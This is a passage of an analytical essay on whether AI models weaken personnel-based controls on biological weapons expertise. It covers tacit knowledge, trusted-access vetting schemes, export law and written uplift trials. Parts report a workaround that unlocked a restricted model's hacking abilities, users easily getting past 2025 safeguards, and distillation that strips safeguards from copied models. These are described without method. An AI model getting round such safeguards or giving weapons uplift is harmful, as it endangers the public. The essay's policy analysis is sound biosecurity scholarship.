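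One is that users have to adapt a protocol to local conditions. She told Hear This Idea about a Belgian researcher who spent a year in New York learning a single step of a published virology experiment. He could do it by the end of the year, but when he went home he couldn't reproduce it, and his colleagues could only guess why. A model might have suggested possible causes, but he would still have had to test them.

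Her second objection, about communal tacit knowledge, led her to criticise one personnel-based control, the grants that kept former Soviet weapons scientists at their institutes. These grants often paid for work on the same pathogens as before. She thinks they worked well where the important knowledge belonged to individuals, but that where it belonged to teams they helped preserve weapons expertise that a team could use if it moved abroad together or Russia restarted its programme. She says she too had at first wanted to keep everyone in place.

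She also argues that analysts focus too narrowly on the design of an agent, when a weapon has to get through many later stages, each with its own skills and ways to fail. Both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. A former Soviet weapons scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, but after she had him go through the process stage by stage, he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

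This objection is stronger against earlier technologies than against a general-purpose assistant. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* lists seven kinds of work that need skill. If a project had an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each (an invented figure), its chance of succeeding at all seven would be about 0.8%.

| What a new tool does (invented figures) | Chance of clearing all seven hurdles |
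|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| Raises one hurdle from 50% to 90% | 1.4% |
| Raises every hurdle from 50% to 70% | 8.2% |

Her point about CRISPR and the other tools is that greatly improving one stage hardly matters. But modest help at every stage multiplies the chance of success about tenfold, and an assistant that knows something about every field could plausibly give such help. The tenfold figure is a simplification, because real stages aren't independent and people can retry the ones they fail. She would also say that fitting the stages together is a separate task that takes good management as well as good advice.

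Her last objection is that novices can't tell good advice from bad, and the 2025 laboratory trial fits it. She adds that experts can judge the advice better but still have to test it in the laboratory. But some of her evidence is outdated. In the interview, which George Mason University (2024) announced that January, her main example of unreliable advice was an early version of ChatGPT that had invented quotations from a nuclear scholar.

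### What she would have governments do

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reasons that if expertise and integration are the real barriers, policy should make both harder to achieve. She recommends strengthening export controls, especially in countries that have few or none. A covert programme that can't buy what it wants from one supplier has to combine equipment and materials that may not work together. It then has to run more experiments, which expose gaps in what its staff know.

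She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, to include on-site inspections. Even an inspection that finds nothing can help, because the prospect of one may lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents. She is wary of regulating AI based on worst cases, and wants bodies such as the US National Academies to study first what working scientists can and can't do with it.

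Her argument bears on security clearances and records checks, though they are not among her recommendations. It supports any control that makes it harder to hire experienced weapons scientists or learn beside them, since such people ended the two years of failure at Stepnogorsk. It gives less support to restricting people who know only civilian biology, because she thinks their expertise doesn't transfer easily to weapons work, so a hostile programme would gain less by recruiting them. SecureBio's reply, that the simplest misuse needs only skills that people learn in weeks, matters most for people with only civilian expertise.

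### Small groups

Nearly all these cases come from large state programmes, whose goals were much more demanding than a terrorist's. In a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Lynn Eden points out that the Soviet Union, for all its inefficiency, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). A small group that wants to cause harm once doesn't need industrial production, so the five years at Stepnogorsk may be a poor guide to how long such a group would take.

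Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, had already found the same obstacles in two small programmes, South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. She thinks secrecy makes these obstacles worse, because people who mustn't talk to each other can't share what they learn. Covert programmes also tend to value loyalty above competence. She told the podcast Hear This Idea that a dentist with no expertise in biology ran one of the South African facilities because the head of the programme trusted him.

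Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that the cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and specialists including microbiologists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax from a rooftop harmed nobody. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its staff had no relevant expertise. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA replied that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that the essay exaggerated the skill that routine laboratory work requires. If the reader is right, a more capable group might get much further without any help from AI, but there are too few cases to settle the question.

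An assistant might also make it easier to work in secret, because a member of a covert group who can't consult colleagues can ask a model instead. The model would not recreate a team's shared habits, and the member would still have to know that there was something to ask. But of the obstacles she describes for small groups, secrecy seems the one that AI is most likely to reduce.

The nuclear field also had a small-group test, the Nth Country Experiment. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three newly qualified physicists, whom it had chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, though they did not have to build anything. This is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since they accept that students have drafted roughly feasible designs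 from public documents. But it means that by the 1960s, keeping designers quiet did little to protect the basic design of a bomb, though controls on people probably did more to protect the skills needed to build one.

### When tools absorb the skill

A barrier made of skill can also fall without anyone recruiting an expert. Dennis's own example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which no longer needs exceptional manual skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes how much the need for skill has fallen. A former student of hers found that the PCR machine automates only the temperature changes, and that people still have to solve the problems it creates. According to George Mason University's summary, her general view is that new tools demand new expertise.

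Human skill is still needed, but the controls depend on that skill being scarce. Far more people can operate and troubleshoot a common laboratory machine than ever had exceptional manual skill at the bench, so a tool that leaves plenty of work for humans can still make a list of known experts much less useful.

Communications technology was having a similar effect long before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued that it had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video, for instance, can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out. But they didn't conclude that the barrier had gone, and they warned that ignoring tacit knowledge distorts the picture of the threat. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, criticised the claim that biology was becoming easy for people outside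 professional laboratories, calling it a set of "myths".

Others expected engineers to remove the barrier on purpose. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) quotes an article that described synthetic biology as a well-funded "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". More than a decade later, this effort has only partly succeeded. Olvera reports that today's automated laboratories suit particular projects and that experts must recalibrate them for each new workflow. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise transferable.

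### Whether an adviser is more than a document

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats an AI model's output as explicit knowledge, much like a protocol. That is literally true, since the output is words and pictures, but unlike a protocol, a model can respond when the reader gets stuck. The 400 pages at Stepnogorsk either left out what the staff needed or didn't help them find it, whereas the visitors could look at what had gone wrong.

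An adviser with the same knowledge could have done much of the visitors' job from a distance if they mostly answered questions, but not if they mostly showed people what to do or brought a way of working together. Her accounts don't separate these kinds of help, so we can't tell from them how much consisted of things the visitors said.

Another of her examples does, and it doesn't involve weapons. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists thought were too good to be true. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed how his colleagues had made the measurements. They had greased the thread holding the sapphire with oil from human skin, while Western scientists used animal grease. The British group then needed about a year of practice to get the same results. She told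 Hear This Idea that scientists persist through that many failures because they have seen the method work.

The tip about the grease fits in a sentence, so an assistant that knew it could pass it on to anyone. That person would still need the year of practice, and might still doubt whether the method worked at all. An assistant also can't repeat know-how that nobody has recorded, although it may be able to work some of it out. People have recorded a great deal about ordinary laboratory problems in papers, manuals and online discussions, but the most specific know-how from secret weapons programmes is much less likely to be in any public text.

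Beginners can't easily ask about habits that experts don't notice in themselves, because a beginner who lacks one won't think to mention it. A camera could help. But when an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a machine that could look at a dish and tell whether the cells were healthy, she doubted it was possible, because the machine would have to contain tacit knowledge.

That now looks like one of the weaker parts of her case. Olvera, who is otherwise sympathetic to it, writes that AI systems can give real-time video feedback on laboratory work. A program can also learn to recognise healthy cells from labelled pictures without anyone explaining what a healthy cell looks like. So a machine may be able to acquire a skill that experts can't put into words.

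An assistant of this kind would still be a poor substitute for a whole team that moved in for three years, as the designers did at Stepnogorsk, but a better one for an expert who answers questions by telephone. It is therefore likely to weaken licensing rules on remote advice more than measures that stop experienced teams from moving abroad together.

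## The case for vetting the users of models

A licence for remote technical advice only works if somebody knows who is giving the help and who is getting it. When a model gives the help, a company or a government can still find out who is asking. A third position on personnel-based controls therefore holds that, if much of the expertise is now in models, a company can clear users to ask its model about a subject instead of clearing the few experts who know it.

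Supporters of vetting users accept part of each of the other two cases. They agree that a good model can stand in for an expert, so a list of known experts leaves out too many people. But they think the most useful help is still scarce, because only a few companies run the best models and each can withhold an ability from people it hasn't checked. In the earlier formula, they want anyone who joins *N* (the capable people) through a model to join *V* (the vetted people) too. The main supporters are the AI companies, which have a commercial reason to favor vetting, since it lets them sell abilities they would otherwise have to block.

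### What the companies check

Such an arrangement is usually called trusted access. Users who pass a check get abilities of a model that the company blocks for everyone else. One example is Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which is available only to vetted security specialists and life scientists. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, but it is on general sale and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

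For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
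| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. For the second tier, it must also show that testing is its business, through evidence such as staff certificates, an accreditation or published work, and attest that it runs background checks. The US government helps review every application for the third tier. Some uses remain banned in all three tiers, including extortion, election interference and anything that causes physical damage.

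AI companies run separate access schemes for life scientists. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Anthropic's models with looser biology safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for selected business customers. OpenAI limits access to organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). It also gives the model free to selected developers and government partners who work on pandemic preparedness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports.

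Another OpenAI scheme covers its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement. Its models give vetted institutions more detail in dual-use areas, where research could be used for good or harm, but still refuse work associated with weapons.

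These schemes mostly check organisations and rely on each organisation to check its own people. In its terms, OpenAI asks customers to run background checks "where appropriate", name someone to watch for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. By contrast, the FBI checks every individual who will handle a listed pathogen. A respectable university can employ someone dangerous, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, single out insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring. Trusted access therefore depends on institutions policing themselves, as the controls on technical knowledge do, although the AI company can usually look at the conversations too. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exemptions for some security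 customers.

The vetted group is also growing quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By October, an individual with a paid subscription could apply for the lowest tier and expect an answer in about two days. This helps people who defend computer systems, and denying them the tools would be hard to justify. But a two-day review can't examine a person's life as closely as the nuclear programmes do, so it probably establishes applicants' identities better than their intentions.

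### Why export law covers a model's answers

American companies may already have a legal duty to know who uses their models. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing US export rules cover what a model writes, even though neither of the responsible departments has issued authoritative guidance.

The argument begins with how the rules define controlled information. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about weapons and other defence articles, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Both define information by its purpose, such as designing, producing or using a controlled item, regardless of its source, so a schematic of a missile guidance system counts whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.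 The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on arms and dual-use exports, similarly defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, according to SIPRI, the institute that published Bromley and Maletta's study.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce such information, working with an expert who had judged for the State Department whether items fell under the arms rules. They questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. They have not published the categories.

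The institute itself calls this test a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check the answers, and a wrong answer about a weapon is much less dangerous than a right one. "Probably controlled" was the testers' judgment, not a government ruling. The test also doesn't measure uplift, since some of the same information might have been easy to find elsewhere. But it makes it hard for a developer to claim that the legal problem is purely hypothetical.

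If a model's answer is an export, the Commerce Department's rules define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" sending the item abroad. A user in China who asks an American model for controlled data is the recipient, so Just Security considers the company that built and runs the model the most defensible choice of exporter. The company decides which safeguards to use and who can use the model. Civil liability is strict, so a company doesn't automatically escape it because a user tricked the model.

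A natural reply is that models learn mostly from public text, and both sets of rules exempt public information. Just Security gives three reasons why the exemptions don't always apply:

- A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, and produce something that no one has ever published.
- The rules set particular conditions for counting as public. The arms rules list specific channels, such as bookshops and libraries, so something on an open website may meet the Commerce Department's test and fail the State Department's.
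- An answer to one user is not a publication, even if anybody could have put the same question to the model.

British and American exemptions for published material made sense as long as few people had the expertise to use it. If a model supplies that expertise, the material becomes more useful to non-experts but remains exempt.

The rules on recipients are even harder to apply to a model. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location as well as the information. Giving the same information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and giving it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A university can check the passport of a foreign engineer it teaches, but a model has only a prompt and some account data, and users can misstate their identity and location. Even deciding whether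 the information is controlled can take an expert hours. A company could block every subject the rules affect, but these include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other ordinary engineering, so the model would lose much of its value.

Just Security recommends that governments concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models can already supply the same information. It doesn't propose verifying the identity of every user. But a company that has checked a customer's nationality, employer and line of work can answer many of the questions that a licence application would raise, which it can't do for an anonymous account. The same reasoning applies inside AI companies, where foreign employees may use unreleased models that have fewer safeguards. The usual remedy is a technology control plan, which includes screening staff and logging what they ask the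 models. So an AI company may have to introduce a conventional personnel-based control for its own workforce.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to apply a nationality rule to a mass-market model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export control directive on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

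The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more restricted model. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the restriction. In its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, "including deemed export".

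The order restricted access to whole models, so it didn't settle whether each answer from a model is an export. But it is good evidence of what happens when a rule designed for laboratories with staff lists is applied to a product with hundreds of millions of users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which already had a short list of approved customers, after the government agreed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

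### Secrets assembled from public sources

Just Security's point about combining scattered facts also matters for security clearances, which don't bind someone who uses a model to work out a secret from public sources.

American classification law only partly covers this. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It lets officials classify a compilation of harmless items if the combination reveals something new, but it usually won't cover a private company's model answering a private user. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on their design wherever the data came from. Even that law has been hard to enforce against private citizens. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a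 journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

That journalist assembled the information himself, as did the three physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. A model could let many more people attempt it, and faster. Vetting users would help in principle, but a company whose staff have no clearance can't easily tell which combinations of public facts are sensitive, since the list of what to protect is itself secret. It would have to block whole subjects or get help from officials, and that help would require giving security clearances to some of the people who build the safeguards.

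### The scientists in Anthropic's report

The best evidence that companies need to know their users comes from the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company withheld the names of the people, institutions, countries and biological agents. All the cases involved trained scientists. Some had state funding, one project was due to take place at a military research institute, and some users reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

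Anthropic's filters produced different results in these cases. In one, they blocked every request for help with research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters confined the work to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In a third, a recent model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

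The last two concerned toxins and venoms, and the filters largely did not intervene, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The people involved were professionals working on new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. A filter can't reliably determine a specialist's intent from a request. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biology abilities, with filters kept for the most dangerous content.

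That conclusion is reasonable, but the cases are weak evidence that anyone was planning a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who points out that all the pathogens concerned are existing public health threats. Studying them is not suspicious in itself, and armed forces, including America's, fund research on diseases that threaten their troops. People who hide their identity to use a blocked service may be trying to keep a weapons project secret, or they may just want the best tools for their careers. Koblentz thinks inferring a secret weapons programme would be a leap. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

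Koblentz would want to judge a case by the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. An AI company can collect some of this from an application form, but finding evidence of a weapons programme is a job for intelligence agencies. Even an honest applicant might not know about the programme. Checks on sincerity would have found nothing wrong with most researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to Anthropic, it employed thousands of them, and most believed that their work was basic or defensive science.

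Vetting users is probably better at keeping out people who can't show that they belong to a credible institution than at spotting a state programme run through one. It could stop a lone amateur who has no laboratory and no employer to vouch for him. To keep out state programmes, a company would have to refuse whole institutions or countries, as Anthropic already does, even though this would also turn away honest scientists there.

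### What honest researchers lose

Scientists in permitted countries have also faced restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. It had found that Fable could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious actor. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash. In August an update cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. The company acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

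Trusted access is supposed to help those people. A large university or drug company with a compliance office should manage the paperwork, but small laboratories and researchers without an institution may not. OpenAI's schemes are only for organisations, and it admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Both companies can also withdraw access at their own discretion. The select agent rules rest on a statute, whereas an AI company that turns down a scientist is applying its own commercial policy.

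The safeguards are voluntary too. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in his response to the Anthropic report that no US policy requires developers to assess advanced models for national security risks in biology. Gounder adds that no law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught some of the requests or to publish what it found. A company that spends heavily on checking its users may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

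### People who go elsewhere

The most obvious limit on vetting is that a person who fails the check can try a different model. This happened in one of the biology cases, where requests that Claude refused went to a competitor's model with looser safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered. People can also use false identities, as the banned reseller's quick return showed. But Anthropic doesn't say that any of the biology users passed its verification checks, so the cases are a poor test of how well those checks would catch an impostor.

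The earlier invented example, in which AI raised the expected number of malicious and capable outsiders from 0.1 to 1, gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose companies now withhold the help from anyone they haven't vetted, but a share *q* of the malicious outsiders gets it anyway. The expected number is then

0.1 + 0.9*q*.

| Malicious outsiders who get the help anyway (invented) | Expected number both capable and malicious |
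|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One in ten | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.55 |
| All | 1 |

Vetting is very valuable in the second row and does nothing in the last. The relevant figure is the share of malicious people who get through, which is likely to be higher than the share of ordinary users who do, because most ordinary users will give up when a model refuses. A company could therefore block nearly all risky requests and still stop only half of the malicious people.

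Open-weight models raise *q* because no company checks who runs them or monitors what users ask. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months.

Specialised tools are a further gap in biology. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that examined 57 leading AI tools for biology in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how hard it was to obtain. Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training, but that doesn't always work. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later gave it a modest ability to work with one such virus.

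The abilities of closed models can also spread to open ones. Developers can train a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories that did this with Claude without permission. It also found in its own research that a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied answers contained little biology. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, but if its finding is right, selling any strong model to the general public helps to shorten the time during which vetting its users matters.

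That makes trusted access another "show slower", in Dennis's phrase. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, and if open-weight models match its abilities in biology some months later, checks on Fable's users will have delayed unvetted access by roughly that long. That is short compared with the years by which scarce expertise delayed the staff at Stepnogorsk, but vetting can impose a new delay with each generation of models, so companies can keep the newest abilities restricted even as older ones spread. Governments could use the time to strengthen controls that work whichever model a person has used. Chan and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis, where a digital design first becomes a physical molecule, as the natural place for one.

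## Written tests: how much models help untrained and trained people

Checking a model's users is worthwhile only if the model gives them help they would otherwise have needed from an expert. Most of the evidence on whether models do this comes from written tests, in which people or models answer questions or write plans without doing any laboratory work.

The better tests have a control group. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same problem. The control group can use the internet and other ordinary resources, while the other group can also use a model, often a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide its capabilities. Specialists then mark all the answers against the same list of requirements. If people with the model average 60 marks and the control group averages 30, the uplift is twofold, or 30 points.

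These tests measure who can produce a good answer on paper. Anthropic, which has run several of them, acknowledges that they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. They also compare the model with a search engine, which the control group has, rather than with an expert someone could recruit. A model can therefore easily beat the control group and still be a poor substitute for the expert. This limitation matters more for personnel-based controls than for AI safety in general.

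The first trials, which RAND and OpenAI reported separately in early 2024, found that the models tested gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone.

### Questions that a search engine can't answer

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which they used to compare AI models with expert virologists on the same questions. They wrote its 322 questions with 57 virologists, who drew many of them from obscure practical problems in their own experiments so that the answers would be hard to look up. AI Frontiers reports that the virologists who took the test got questions from their own sub-fields that they had not helped to write or review. OpenAI's GPT-4o still outscored 53% of them, and its o3 model outscored about 95%.

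Models have improved since. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% in November 2025, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026.

Strict marking helps explain why specialists averaged only 22%. Each question contains several statements, and an answer earns a mark only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *s*, independently. The chance of earning the mark is then *s*⁶. A specialist who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judges 91% correctly would score about 58%. The model's real advantage may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores, although a person following a long procedure may also need to get every judgment right.

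AI Frontiers considers the test a reasonable proxy for useful skill in virology. That seems fair for someone who can already describe what has gone wrong, but each question describes the problem, and a beginner in the lab would first have to notice it.

### Novices with a model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's ability novices gain by using it. Most of the researchers came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They used eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

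Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and working with the internet alone. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, some with models and some without. The models dated from mid-2025 and included o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People in the control condition had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results, so the condition differed from ordinary internet use.

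Novices with models had 4.16 times the control group's odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p* of a correct answer. Their accuracy was just over 17%, about three and a half times the control group's 5% or so. That is a large uplift, but novices with models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On the other set, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same (58% for the control group and 53% with models). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for the right source. If so, much of a model's value to novices lies in finding that source. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions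 and the models sometimes refused to help.

Four of the sets had scores from experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a specialist working quickly, but not how the specialist would have done with the same time.

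The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On another set, LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models beat the models alone. That result is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the questions online.

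These results give some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't tell good advice from bad. About 83% of participants with models tried to check the answers, yet when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. However, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. As models become more reliable, novices have less need to judge their advice, at least on written tests.

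The study is also relevant to the case for vetting users. Nearly 90% of the participants who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. These were ordinary commercial safeguards from 2025, well before the much stricter filters on Fable 5.

Anthropic had run smaller trials of its own, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people with the internet alone, but each group had only eight to ten members. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products.

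### Biologists with a model

Anthropic has also tested people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. It describes these trials in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. In one trial, repeated with several models, participants write a complete protocol for a difficult task in virology. Graders score the protocol and check it for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

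| Model | Average score with the model | Ratio to the internet-only group | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 | about 1.7 | 4.3 |

Anthropic published the first three results together in November 2025. The Mythos Preview trial followed in April 2026, and its control group averaged about 0.37.

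The last two ratios show why a single uplift figure can mislead. Biologists with Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than those with Opus 4.5, but the uplift ratio was lower, partly because the newer control group did slightly better than the older one. The newer control group had only six members, so one unusually good or bad protocol could have moved its average noticeably. The newer trial also gave people three days instead of four.

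Anthropic also changed its standard between the two trials. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, it said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met that standard, but by then Anthropic was using a limit of 1.8, reasoning that the task concerns a published procedure. The stricter limit is defensible, because nobody produced a complete protocol and the best attempt still had two critical failures. But Anthropic's reassurances are harder to trust when it changes the limit as its models approach it.

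Mythos Preview also did the task five times on its own and averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists had with its help. As with the novices, there is little sign that the people using the model did better than it did alone.

### Generalists against specialists

Two later exercises come closer to testing whether a model can replace a specialist. In June 2026, Anthropic set six teams a defensive problem in plant disease. Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models, and had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

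Anthropic ran a similar exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans the specialists had written. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

These results suggest that a model greatly narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but they are weak evidence that it closes the gap. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places one time in five by chance. Every team had the model, so we don't know how far apart they would have been without it. The estimate of working days is the graders' guess, and no one tested whether the plans would work.

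Anthropic's threshold for its more serious category of chemical and biological risk concerns nearly the same assumption that personnel-based controls rely on. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but might already be able to replace such specialists in a few areas. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross it either, because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

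*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the September verdict but criticizes it for depending on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also criticizes Anthropic for not asking any outside group to check the verdict. The small number of experts matters because their ratings differed widely. Two of the three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero, the rating for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

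Even if the verdict is right, models could still weaken personnel-based controls. A licence for technical assistance covers ordinary engineers and biologists as well as the world's best, so a model that gives the advice of a competent specialist could weaken it without crossing Anthropic's threshold. Models are also still improving. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, which has since replaced 5.1, scored 85% on a test of protein design, compared with 79% for 5.1.

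### Who gains most

Experts who have tested these models differ on who benefits most. Several who tried Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field. In chemistry tests, Mythos 5 helped users more if they had more expertise, although people without specialist knowledge also did better with it than people who had only the internet. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

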